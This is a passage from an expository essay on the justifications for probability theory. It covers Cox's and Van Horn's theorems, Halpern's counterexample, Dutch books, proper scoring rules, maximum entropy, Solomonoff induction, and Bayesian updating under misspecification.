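This is the product rule. Certainty has to be 1 on this scale, because joining a certain proposition to B doesn't change the plausibility of B. Impossibility is 0 by convention.

The remaining rule concerns negation. Assume that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, through a decreasing function S. Let x be the plausibility of heavy rain tomorrow and y the plausibility of any rain at all. The robot can reach "rain, but not heavy rain" by starting from rain or by starting from the absence of heavy rain, and the two results must agree:

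$$y\,S\!\left(\frac{x}{y}\right) = S(x)\,S\!\left(\frac{S(y)}{S(x)}\right)$$

The solutions have the form S(x)ᵐ = 1 − xᵐ for some positive number m. If we relabel once more, replacing p with pᵐ, the product rule still holds and we get the sum rule, p(A | C) + p(not A | C) = 1. "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A", so we can write the product rule both ways, set the two equal and divide to get Bayes' rule. In the factory example, the product rule gave 0.90 × 0.01, and adding the faulty and sound machines with ringing alarms used both rules.

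Engineers still rely on this derivation. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, which proposes building robots on Bayesian principles, De Vries (2026) argues that any alternative to Bayesian machine learning would violate Cox's axioms.

### Halpern's twelve states

That conclusion depends on more assumptions than de Vries lists. The two-route argument shows only that F satisfies its equation for values of x, y and z that occur together in the robot's beliefs. The proof that F is multiplication requires the equation to hold for all values. A robot with finitely many propositions has only finitely many plausibilities, so most combinations never occur.

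The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, used this gap to construct an example with 12 possible states of the world. The states fall into four groups of three, and each state has a weight. The degree of belief in a set of states is its share of the weight, as in ordinary probability, except for one tiny change, δ, in the last group.

| Group | Relative weights | First state, given the first two | First two, given all three | First state, given all three |
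|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F has to turn the two middle numbers into the one on the right. Let x, y and z be 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Combining y and z gives 5/19 (group 2), and combining x with that result gives (3 − δ)/19 (group 4). Combining x and y instead gives 3/11 (group 1), and combining that result with z gives 3/19 (group 3). So F does not satisfy the equation, and Halpern proves that no relabelling can turn these beliefs into probabilities. Yet the reasoner never reaches two answers to one question, because no single chain of propositions in the example has these three plausibilities. Its F is smooth and increasing, and its S is the usual 1 − x.

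The mathematician Jeff Paris repaired the theorem by assuming that the plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values, which requires infinitely many states. A finite problem can meet this condition if the reasoner also has beliefs about an endless supply of coin tosses. Another repair is to require that the same F and S apply in every problem the reasoner might face. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, finds these assumptions strong, partly because they exclude a scale of belief with finitely many grades. He also corrects his earlier claim that Cox had overlooked the difficulty. Cox had noticed it, and assumed that the equation for F holds for all values. Halpern thinks this makes the theorem less persuasive, because that equation, together with smoothness, is enough to make F equivalent to multiplication once the plausibilities are rescaled.

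A designer who wants a single robot to handle every problem has a good reason to accept the same F for all of them, so the repaired theorem is still a serious argument for that purpose. Halpern suspects that all the exceptions are close to probability functions, and he says he is not suggesting that anyone abandon probability. But his example refutes the claim that a few harmless-looking requirements are enough to single out probability theory.

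### Van Horn's theorem

In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, Van Horn (2017) avoids the gap by starting from different requirements. He requires an extended logic to keep four features of ordinary logic, without assuming that plausibilities are numbers or even that any two can be compared. First, logically equivalent statements are interchangeable. Second, introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation changes nothing else. Third, adding information about an unrelated matter also changes nothing else. Fourth, if the premise guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, A must be strictly less plausible than B.

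From these requirements he proves that plausibilities must behave like probabilities, and he also obtains their values:

$$P(A \mid X) = \frac{\text{number of cases in which A and X are both true}}{\text{number of cases in which X is true}}$$

A case here is an assignment of true or false to every basic statement. Gigerenzer's gynaecologists applied this formula when they counted 9 women with cancer among 98 positive tests. They could do this because somebody had told them how many of the 1,000 women had cancer. In Van Horn's scheme, the premise X must contain that information and everything else the reasoner knows.

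The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected that weighting cases equally can leave a reasoner unable to learn from experience. If the premise X contains no information about how a series of coin tosses are related, every sequence of heads and tails counts as one case, and the probability of heads is still one half after 100 heads in a row. Van Horn replies, following Jaynes, that Carnap left the relevant knowledge out of the premise. If X also includes the information that the coin has some fixed but unknown tendency towards heads, and how that tendency relates to the tosses, the same counting formula makes heads more probable after a run of heads.

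This answers Carnap, but it moves the hard choice into the premise, where someone has to decide that the tosses share a tendency and what values that tendency can take. Van Horn also leaves open whether all background knowledge can take the form of propositions. In a discussion of his post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, a reader noted that the requirement about strict plausibility is strong, since it gives a positive probability to every case that the premise does not rule out. The reply was that a reasoner with no information against a case has no basis for calling it impossible.

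### What propositional logic leaves out

David Chapman, who has published research on AI, objects to the scope of these theorems in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on his site Meaningness. Cox and Van Horn extend propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or" and "not" and ignores the internal structure of each basic statement. It cannot infer that Socrates is mortal from the premises that he is a man and that all men are mortal. Propositional logic treats these as three unrelated statements, because its notation doesn't show that two of them concern Socrates. Mathematicians use predicate logic for such inferences, which has variables for objects and words such as "all" and "some".

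Chapman illustrates the problem with an example about monsters called grues. To interpret a formula such as P(eaten | grue) = 0.9, a human reader has to supply the information that a grue is nearby and that it would eat the reader. When there are several caves and several grues, the formula doesn't specify who is where. Unlimited computing power would not remove this limit on what the notation can express.

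This objection can be answered when the objects form a known, finite list. Van Horn explains that "All men are mortal" can then become a long series of statements joined by "and", one for each man. One participant in the discussion of his post imagined ten ravens and ten crows, each either black or white. A reasoner can assign a probability to each of the roughly one million possible arrangements and then answer any question about them. But a new bird would require a new list, and a general reasoner doesn't know in advance how many things the world contains. Van Horn shows how to treat some infinite problems as limits of finite ones, but general laws remain awkward in infinite cases. In Carnap's system, a law about infinitely many objects had probability zero however many favourable instances anyone had seen. The theorems therefore support probability as a way of weighing statements, but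 they don't provide the language that a reasoning system also needs for making statements about objects.

### Dutch books

The betting argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. In it, an agent's degree of belief in an outcome is the price at which the agent would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome happens. Suppose a machine is either faulty or sound, and the agent prices a ticket on "faulty" at 0.6 and a ticket on "sound" at 0.5. If a bookmaker sells the agent both tickets, the agent pays 1.1 and receives 1 either way. If the prices were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would buy both tickets for 0.9 and collect 1 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss a Dutch book.

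De Finetti proved that any prices that break the axioms of probability are open to a Dutch book. Conversely, prices that obey the axioms are not, because each ticket's price equals its expected value under the agent's own probabilities. Any finite package of tickets therefore has an expected gain of zero, so it cannot lose in every outcome.

All these bets happen at one time, so they say nothing about how beliefs should change. Jaynes's robot needs no separate argument on this point, because (A | BC) stands from the start for the plausibility it assigns to A after learning B. For an agent with betting prices, the philosopher David Lewis devised another Dutch book. Suppose an engineer has the right probabilities for the factory alarm: 9.81% that it will sound, and 9.2% that the machine is faulty given that it sounds. But like many of the gynaecologists, she will jump to 90% on hearing it.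 The bookmaker proceeds in three steps:

- He buys a ticket from her for 9.20 dollars, which obliges her to pay him 100 dollars if the machine is faulty. If the alarm stays silent, the deal is off and he gets his money back.
- He sells her a ticket for 7.93 dollars that pays her 80.80 dollars if the alarm sounds.
- If the alarm sounds, he sells her a 100-dollar ticket on the fault for 90 dollars.

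Each price is fair by her probabilities at the time. If the alarm stays silent, she loses 7.93 dollars. If it sounds, the payoffs of the two tickets on the fault cancel out, leaving her down 80.80 dollars on their prices. The other ticket pays her 80.80 dollars, which covers that loss but not the 7.93 dollars she paid for it, so she again loses 7.93 dollars. She can avoid every book of this kind only by planning to adopt the old P(H | E) as her new probability of H.

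Critics usually object that losing money is a practical misfortune, while the argument was supposed to be about belief. An agent can also refuse to bet, or never meet a bookmaker. Defenders, including Ramsey on a common reading, answer that the loss only reveals an inconsistency. The agent that pays 0.6 and 0.5 for the separate tickets values the pair at 1.1 but knows it is worth 1, so it has put two values on the same thing. This argument is better than the one about money, but it assumes that the value of a package is the sum of the values of its parts. Someone who doubted that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes should be added could doubt that assumption too.

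Lewis's argument also requires the bookmaker to know beforehand how the engineer will react. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker can't plan bets that guarantee a profit against an agent with no fixed rule for changing its beliefs. David Christensen noted that a bookmaker can also make a guaranteed profit from a husband and wife who disagree about the odds, and nobody concludes that either of them is irrational. So it isn't obvious why a person's beliefs today must fit with her beliefs tomorrow. The argument is most convincing against someone who plans to update in a way that conflicts with her present probabilities, and less so against someone who simply changes her mind.

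Researchers also use Dutch books to test whether the probabilities that language models state are coherent.

### Accuracy

An argument that doesn't involve money starts from the idea that a belief is better the closer it is to the truth. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) measure closeness with a penalty. Glenn Brier's penalty is the squared error from Lehner's example, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0. It is proper, meaning that an honest report always has the lowest expected penalty. A forecaster who believes a claim to degree 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. The absolute difference is not proper, because she would expect a penalty of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and only 0.47 from exaggerating to 0.65.

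Suppose someone gives heavy rain a probability of 0.95 and any rain a probability of 0.55. These probabilities are incoherent because heavy rain can't be more probable than rain of any kind. The table compares this forecast's total penalty with those of two coherent forecasts.

| Weather | Heavy 0.95, any 0.55 | Heavy 0.60, any 0.90 | Heavy 0.75, any 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
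| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent forecasts do better than the incoherent one in all three kinds of weather, so the forecaster could have worked this out without knowing which would occur. Neither coherent forecast always beats the other, since one wins if light rain falls and the other wins otherwise.

Predd and colleagues prove that this happens in general. For any finite set of events and any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a higher penalty than some coherent forecast in every possible outcome, and no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. The reason is geometric. Each forecast in the rain example is a point in a square, with the probability of heavy rain on one axis and the probability of rain on the other. The three kinds of weather are three of the square's corners,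 and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The forecast (0.95, 0.55) lies outside the triangle, and the nearest point inside it, (0.75, 0.75), is closer to all three of the triangle's corners. Moving to that point always lowers the penalty by at least the squared distance between the two forecasts, here 0.08. For other proper rules, a different measure of distance replaces the squared distance. For the logarithmic penalty, it is the KL divergence, summed over the events.

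Later mathematicians proved the result without assuming that the total penalty is a sum over events, and Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition that he proved optimal. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, connect the result to the betting argument. They show that for a large class of proper rules, if the scores form a finite sum, a forecaster has no uniformly better rival exactly when she is coherent in de Finetti's sense.

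The result depends heavily, however, on requiring the rule to be proper. Take three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and a coherent forecaster who gives each of them probability 1/3. Under the unsquared difference, her penalty is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Someone who gives all three outcomes probability 0 has a penalty of 1 whichever one happens, so this incoherent forecast is certain to beat the coherent one. A defender of the theorem can answer that a measure of accuracy should not reward people for misreporting what they believe. This is a good reason to use proper rules when collecting forecasts. It is a weaker reason to say that only proper rules measure closeness to the truth, because the definition of "proper" already uses probabilities to average the penalties.

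### Refusing to give a single number

The theorems of Cox, de Finetti, and Predd and colleagues all assume one number for each proposition, but several systems don't supply one. Chapman mentions someone who thinks a probability is between 0.3 and 0.8, and for whom anything more exact would be meaningless. Imprecise probability keeps the interval, usually by working with a set of probability distributions. In betting terms, such a reasoner buys a ticket for 0.3 or less, sells it for 0.8 or more, and doesn't trade in between. Dempster–Shafer theory, named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities. If an instrument that works 80% of the time reports a fault, 0.8 goes to "faulty" and 0.2 to "faulty or sound", because a broken instrument is no evidence either way. Belief in a fault is then 0.8, but belief in its absence is 0, not the 0.2 that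 probability theory would require. Shafer therefore rejects Cox's assumption that belief in a claim determines belief in its negation. Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, for machines that never have enough knowledge or time. It gives a statement a frequency, which is the share of the evidence in its favour, and a confidence, which is w/(w + k) for w pieces of evidence and a constant k, usually 1. Nine favourable cases out of ten give a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.91, while 900 out of 1,000 give the same frequency and a confidence of 0.999. A Bayesian can record the same difference with a distribution over the unknown frequency that narrows as evidence accumulates, so the extra number alone is no reason to give up probability. Chapman, who disclaims expertise in these alternatives, found few if any successful applications.

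### Coherent but unreasonable

In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts the premises of the theorems for the sake of argument, but concludes that someone building a reasoning system learns very little from them because the axioms exclude so little. With one conclusion and six pieces of evidence, the conclusion has 64 probabilities, one for each combination of evidence the reasoner might have. Any 64 numbers between 0 and 1 are consistent with the axioms.

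In Davis's main example, an experimenter shows people photographs of Roman Catholic priests, all male, and asks after each one how likely it is that all 400,000 priests in the world are male. Suppose a person with no knowledge of the church treats the sex of each priest as a separate toss of a fair coin. Every photograph then reveals the sex of one priest and nothing about the others. After 399,990 photographs of men, the probability that the last ten priests are also men is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. This person is coherent and updates correctly at every step. (Van Horn's formula gives the same answer if the premise says nothing about how the priests are connected.)

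A more sensible person reserves some probability for the possibility that there is a rule. If she begins with 10% for "all male", 10% for "all female" and the rest spread evenly over the mixtures, 11 photographs bring her to 60% for "all male". Without the reserved probability, an even spread gives "all male" only 0.25% after 1,000 photographs. But her prior would be foolish if the photographs showed babies born in Brazil last year, because the coin-tossing model is close to the truth there, and a long run of boys should make people doubt that the sample is random. Davis concludes that someone who swapped the two models would be far more irrational, in the ordinary sense of the word, than people who make the usual mistake about Linda the bank teller, although only the Linda mistake breaks an axiom.

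Even very odd answers can be coherent. Davis imagines a subject who gives "all priests are male" a probability of 10% before seeing any photographs, 90% after one or two, and 10% again after three. These answers fit Bayes' rule if the subject believes, as the axioms allow, that the experimenter would almost certainly show no photographs if the claim were false and almost certainly stop at two if it were true.

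The theorems also don't show whether a coherent model is useful in practice. Davis describes an exam with ten questions, where five correct answers are needed to pass and the result largely decides who gets a job. Predicting that candidates who pass will be hired and the others won't is correct 90% of the time. A general probabilistic model that links the ten answers directly to the decision needs 1,024 numbers, and about a million records to estimate them with any accuracy. A probabilist can write down the simple rule and attach a probability of 90% to it, but that adds practically nothing.

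Davis agrees that someone with a well-founded probabilistic model will generally do better to apply the rules of probability to it than to manipulate its numbers in some other way. This is a fair statement of what the theorems establish. They concern how a set of beliefs should fit together and leave the choice of the set almost entirely open.

Even the factory monitor with a prior of 50% instead of 1% satisfies the theorems' conditions. No bookmaker can build a Dutch book against it. No other set of probabilities is more accurate in every outcome, and if the machine turns out to be faulty, the monitor's answer of 91% will receive a lower penalty than the calibrated 9.2%. Jaynes's requirement that equal states of knowledge get equal plausibilities would even lead to the 50% prior, for a robot that knows only that a machine is either faulty or sound. Maximum entropy and universal priors are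 attempts to choose starting probabilities in a more principled way. A mechanic could prefer the 1% prior simply because somebody inspected the machines and found a fault in one out of every hundred.

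## Choosing the prior and the hypotheses

An inspection record is a good reason for the 1% prior only if the next machines resemble the inspected ones, and a mechanic who expects them to is already relying on a prior. Bayes' rule can't supply that prior, because someone has to list the hypotheses and give each one a probability before the rule can multiply those probabilities by the likelihoods.

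Carnap objected that a reasoner may never learn if it gives every possibility the same probability, even though that might seem the fairest choice. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, so most people would expect it to return 0 for 0. However, 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations. Of these, 19¹⁵ return 0 for 0, and just as many return each of the other 18 numbers. A reasoner that started by giving every function the same probability would therefore give 0 a probability of 1/19, the same as before the observations.

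Experience with earlier problems doesn't help if the reasoner starts with equal probabilities for every possible series of problems, because the same count applies. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. If a population starts with equal numbers of creatures computing each possible function, and those that answer wrongly die each day, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to expect some patterns more than others, and that bias can't come from data alone. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), Bayesians usually respond that rationality doesn't single out a prior. Advocates of maximum entropy and of Solomonoff induction think they can say more about which prior to choose.

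### Maximum entropy

The entropy of a probability distribution measures how uncertain it leaves a reasoner:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of a race between eight horses. One has a 1/2 chance of winning, the next three have 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four have 1/64 each. The entropy is 2 bits, so a well-chosen code can report the winner in two binary digits on average. If all the horses had the same chance, the entropy would be 3 bits, the maximum for eight outcomes.

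Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with the available information. In *Maxwell's daemon, the Turing machine, and Jaynes' robot*, Toffoli (2004) explains that any other choice would ignore information the reasoner has or assume information it lacks. He expects the reasoner to replace this distribution after the first trial, and doesn't claim that it is the "real" one. Jaynes considered such probabilities objective because they depend only on the information and not on anyone's opinions or hopes.

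His standard illustration, from lectures in 1962, is a die that someone has tossed a very large number of times. The average number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5. What is the probability of each face on the next toss? Many distributions have an average of 4.5. One gives half its probability to 4 and half to 5, but its entropy is only 1 bit, and nothing in the problem rules out the other faces. Maximizing the entropy while holding the average at 4.5 gives

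$$P_n = \frac{e^{-\lambda n}}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} e^{-\lambda k}}$$

where n is the number of spots and λ is whatever number makes the average come out right. Here λ is about −0.37, so each face is 1.45 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. The entropy is 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die.

Van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, gets different answers by describing the die differently. He supposes that each face has a fixed but unknown chance of coming up, and that the reasoner has beliefs about these chances. The reasoner can then either maximize the entropy of those beliefs, under the same constraint on the average, or start with a flat prior over all possible sets of chances and update on the average by Bayes' rule.

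| Face | Jaynes | Maximum entropy over chances | Bayesian updating over chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 16.5% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 24.0% | 21.8% | 26.2% |
| 6 | 34.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Van Enk thinks it is rather futile to argue over which probability for a six is best, because the chance of a six is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in both of his solutions. That is fair for a single toss, but the difference matters to someone betting that the next two tosses will both be sixes. Bayesian updating gives that bet a 15.5% chance of winning, because a first six is evidence that the die favours sixes. Multiplying Jaynes's 34.7% by itself gives 12%, which assumes that the first toss gives no information about the die. Jaynes accepted that his solution covered only one toss.

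The methods also disagree when the average is 3.5. Jaynes's method gives every face the same probability, as if the reasoner didn't know the average. Bayesian updating gives 14.1% each to 1 and 6 and 19.3% each to 3 and 4, because an average of exactly 3.5 rules out almost every set of chances, and those that remain favour the middle faces overall. Jaynes's method also depends on how the outcomes are described. Van Enk cites the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's observation that the answer changes if the list of outcomes also records which sides of the die are visible after the toss, even though which sides are visible seems irrelevant to the number on top.

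Quantities that vary continuously make the problem worse. Suppose an engineer knows only that an alarm's false-alarm rate is between 1% and 25%. If she spreads her probability evenly over the rates, there is a 33% chance that the rate is below 9%. She could also describe the alarm by the average number of fault-free machines per false alarm, which is between 4 and 100. If she spreads her probability evenly over that number instead, the chance that the rate is below 9% is 93%. Harold Jeffreys devised a prior that gives the same answer on either scale, here 48%. But this prior depends on the planned experiment, so she would need another one if she decided to test machines until the first false alarm instead of testing a fixed number.

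Maximum entropy is therefore a good way to avoid adding assumptions once someone has settled on a description. It doesn't choose the description.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that would cover every pattern a computer can produce. The data are a string of 0s and 1s, the hypotheses are programs, and shorter programs get more weight. Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous. The prior probability of a string x is

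$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The sum covers every program whose output begins with x. For the weights to work as probabilities, their sum must not exceed 1. Bédard proves that this holds whenever no program is the beginning of another. The four codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. M(x) is also the probability that the machine will print x if someone writes its program by tossing a coin.

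The reasoner calculates the probability that the next bit is 1 by dividing M(x followed by 1) by M(x). Suppose the data are 01 repeated ten times. A 15-bit program might print 01 forever, and a 22-bit program might print it ten times and then print only 1s. Both fit the data perfectly, but the shorter one has 2⁷ = 128 times the prior weight. If these were the only two programs, the odds would be 128 to 1 that the next bit is 0.

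The main argument for this prior is a theorem about how quickly its predictions improve. If the data come from any computable probability distribution μ, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\big(M(0 \mid x_{1:t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{1:t})\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + c$$

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and c is a constant. Each term on the left is the expected squared error of one prediction, so the sum of these errors is finite even over an infinite sequence. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the sum is at most about 347, ignoring the constant. The expected number of predictions that miss the correct probability by more than 0.1 is then below 35,000, however long the sequence.

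Sterkenburg gives a related result that needs no assumption about where the data come from. A mixture that gives some predictor a weight w assigns any sequence at least w times the probability that predictor gives it. Under the logarithmic penalty, the mixture's total penalty is therefore at most log(1/w) higher than the predictor's. For a predictor with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the difference is at most 1,000 bits.

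Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no algorithm can determine this for all programs. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. But a prediction is the ratio of two such sums, so the estimated ratio may rise or fall as the computer continues, and nobody can tell when it is close enough.

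Better programming can't get around this, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that for any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by calculating its prediction at each step and choosing a next bit that it gave a probability of 50% or less. The resulting sequence is computable, so a universal predictor should learn it, but this predictor never does.

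The formula also depends on the universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, a program that translates between them, so the programs they need for the same output differ in length by no more than the length of an interpreter. Mathematicians call this invariance. The difference matters little for very long sequences, but it can change the prior greatly. If one hypothesis needs a program 1,000 bits longer than its rival's on one machine, and a program of the same length on another, changing machines changes the ratio of their priors by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Evidence can offset this, but it would take, for example, 1,000 observations that were each twice as probable under the hypothesis with the longer program as under its rival. Sterkenburg adds that if one may choose the machines after seeing the sequence, their probabilities for it can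 differ by any factor.

### The dispute over universal induction

Solomonoff's supporters often call his predictor a gold standard that real systems should approximate. Sterkenburg argues that this advice is nearly empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. The ideal's distinctive merit is that it eventually learns every computable pattern, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable approximation can do this. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the ideal's success, since the proof of that success requires only that the mixture give every hypothesis some positive weight, whether or not simple ones get more. He concludes that developers should work out which inductive bias their method has and when that bias is appropriate.

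Ebtekar and colleagues answer that this doesn't explain why any bias deserves trust. If developers appeal to past success, the counting argument about earlier problems applies again. They propose instead to compare a learner only with methods that someone in its position could use. They give the universal machine access to a store of data, q, which contains everything available to the learner, such as its own code and a copy of the web. They call this store the learner's "information vantage point". The text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of bits to write out, but a short command can fetch it from the store. A specialized programming language also takes few bits to specify if its interpreter is in the store, so the choice of machine matters much less.

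Their main theorem concerns M^q, Solomonoff's predictor with access to q. For any other predictor with code p, and any data x,

$$L(M^q, x) - L(p, x) \;\le\; \log \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + \text{constant}$$

where L is the total logarithmic penalty. The fraction on the right measures how much more probable the data become for a reasoner who can also read p. A predictor with next year's share prices written into its code could beat M^q, but only by as much as its code reveals about those prices. If its code contains a long list of random numbers unrelated to the data, the list gives it no advantage.

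This improves on the older bound, which grew with the length of the rival's code even when most of that code was irrelevant. It also partly answers the objection about machines, because a developer has a reason to put one body of information in q and not another. But M^q is still uncomputable, and the vantage point doesn't account for the computation needed to find anything. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They also acknowledge that every computable predictor can fall infinitely far behind another that runs in about the same time. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for any system that someone could build.

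Their title also claims that universal induction is needed to explain why learned systems succeed on new data. The theorem can't establish this, since it concerns an ideal predictor and not neural networks. The evidence about networks is suggestive. Chris Mingard and colleagues chose a network's weights at random and found that it computed true-or-false functions with short descriptions far more often than complicated ones. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but points out that they measured simplicity with an ordinary compression method, and that the result identifies one particular bias, which happens to suit much real data. Researchers still have to find out which data it doesn't suit. Sterkenburg's position on explaining actual networks is stronger, because Ebtekar and colleagues themselves leave open whether the bias extends to short programs in general.

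### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025) make a much bolder claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. They say they have proved that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction.

Wan and Mei's proof turns the language model into a set of programs. A good predictor can compress text, since a code can give short descriptions to the tokens the model rates as likely. For any text x, they build a program from the model's weights, a compressed version of x, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed for continuing the text. Training improves the model's predictions, which shortens the compressed part. They then sum 2^(−program length) over all seeds and call the result an approximation to M(x).

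Wan and Mei's argument depends mostly on building the model's weights into the universal machine, so that they don't count towards a program's length. Otherwise, any program that included a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights would be at least 1.6 trillion bits long, and its contribution to M(x) would be negligible. But anyone could build in a bad predictor the same way. Sterkenburg objects to this freedom in choosing the machine, and Wan and Mei use it to fit the machine to the model whose closeness to the ideal is in question.

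The step from the prior to predictions has a separate flaw. Wan and Mei show that their sum is no greater than M(x), then assume that the ratio of two of their sums is close to the ratio of the corresponding values of M. But lower bounds on two numbers don't determine their ratio. From their sums they derive a prediction for the next token equal to the language model's own probability times a factor that is the same for every token. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes this factor and leaves the model's own prediction, so the calculation only confirms that a sum built from a language model predicts like that model.

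Wan and Mei also report that models classified texts better when the prompt contained examples whose correct answers the models had given low confidence. This is useful, but many theories of learning would predict that surprising examples teach more. Other researchers have trained networks directly on the output of random programs, which is a more promising way to look for a resemblance.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

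Solomonoff's prior was meant to leave out no computable pattern, but a system with limited memory has to leave out most of them. It will often be misspecified, like the engineer who considers false-alarm rates of only 5% and 9% when the real rate is 20%. In a typical record of 100 sound machines with 20 false alarms, her odds in favour of 9% grow by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.09}{0.05}\right)^{20}\left(\frac{0.91}{0.95}\right)^{80} \approx 4{,}000$$

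With enough data, the posterior usually concentrates in this way on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the reasoner can become almost certain of one and later of the other. Suppose a coin is fair, but she considers only a 25% and a 75% chance of heads. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and every tail divides them by three. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an unremarkable result, the odds are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. Later, tails will be ahead by as much, and she will be just as certain of 25%. She would have done better to keep giving half her confidence to each hypothesis, because they average to 50%, the true chance of heads.

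A mixture of bad hypotheses can thus predict better than any one of them, and the statisticians Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found that this can make Bayesian updating go badly wrong. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017), they fitted curves to 100 data points. The hypotheses were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and all of them assumed the same amount of random noise at every position along the curve. About half the points lay exactly at (0, 0), on the correct curve, and the rest were noisy. So every hypothesis was false, although one of them had the correct curve and was the closest to the truth in KL divergence. The posterior nevertheless favoured complicated curves that followed the noise and predicted new points poorly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), ordinary updating did very well.

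The complicated curves agree near zero and spread out elsewhere. Their average gives a narrow range of predictions where the data have no noise and a wide range where the data are noisy, which no single hypothesis can do. This mixture gets a better logarithmic score than the correct curve, so updating shifts probability toward the complicated curves, even though each of them is a bad curve.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to weaken the evidence. In tempered updating, the posterior is

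$$p_\eta(h \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid h)^{\eta}\,p(h)$$

where h is a hypothesis, D is the data and η is a number between 0 and 1, the learning rate. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the reasoner ignores the data. To choose η, their method predicts each observation from the earlier ones, using a single hypothesis drawn at random from the tempered posterior instead of the average over all of them. It keeps the η with the lowest total penalty. A mixture of bad curves then gets no credit for its average. In the experiment the method chose a learning rate of about 0.4, roughly as if 100 observations were worth 40, and its predictions were very good.

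Tempering can't add a missing hypothesis. With η = 0.4, the engineer's odds of 4,000 to 1 fall to about 28 to 1, but more data will still make her certain of 9%. She also gives up the protection of the theorems, because if she plans to update this way, Lewis's bookmaker can take money from her. Her best defence is that he treats her probabilities as her real beliefs, when she knows that her model is wrong.

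### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, and Alex Appel began publishing a different answer, which they call infra-Bayesianism. It belongs to the same family as imprecise probability, since each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. A hypothesis can specify that every second bit of a sequence is 0 and leave the other bits open. It is true if the world fits what it specifies, so a small reasoner can have a true hypothesis about a world too complicated for it to model. The reasoner chooses the plan with the best result under the worst distribution in the set.

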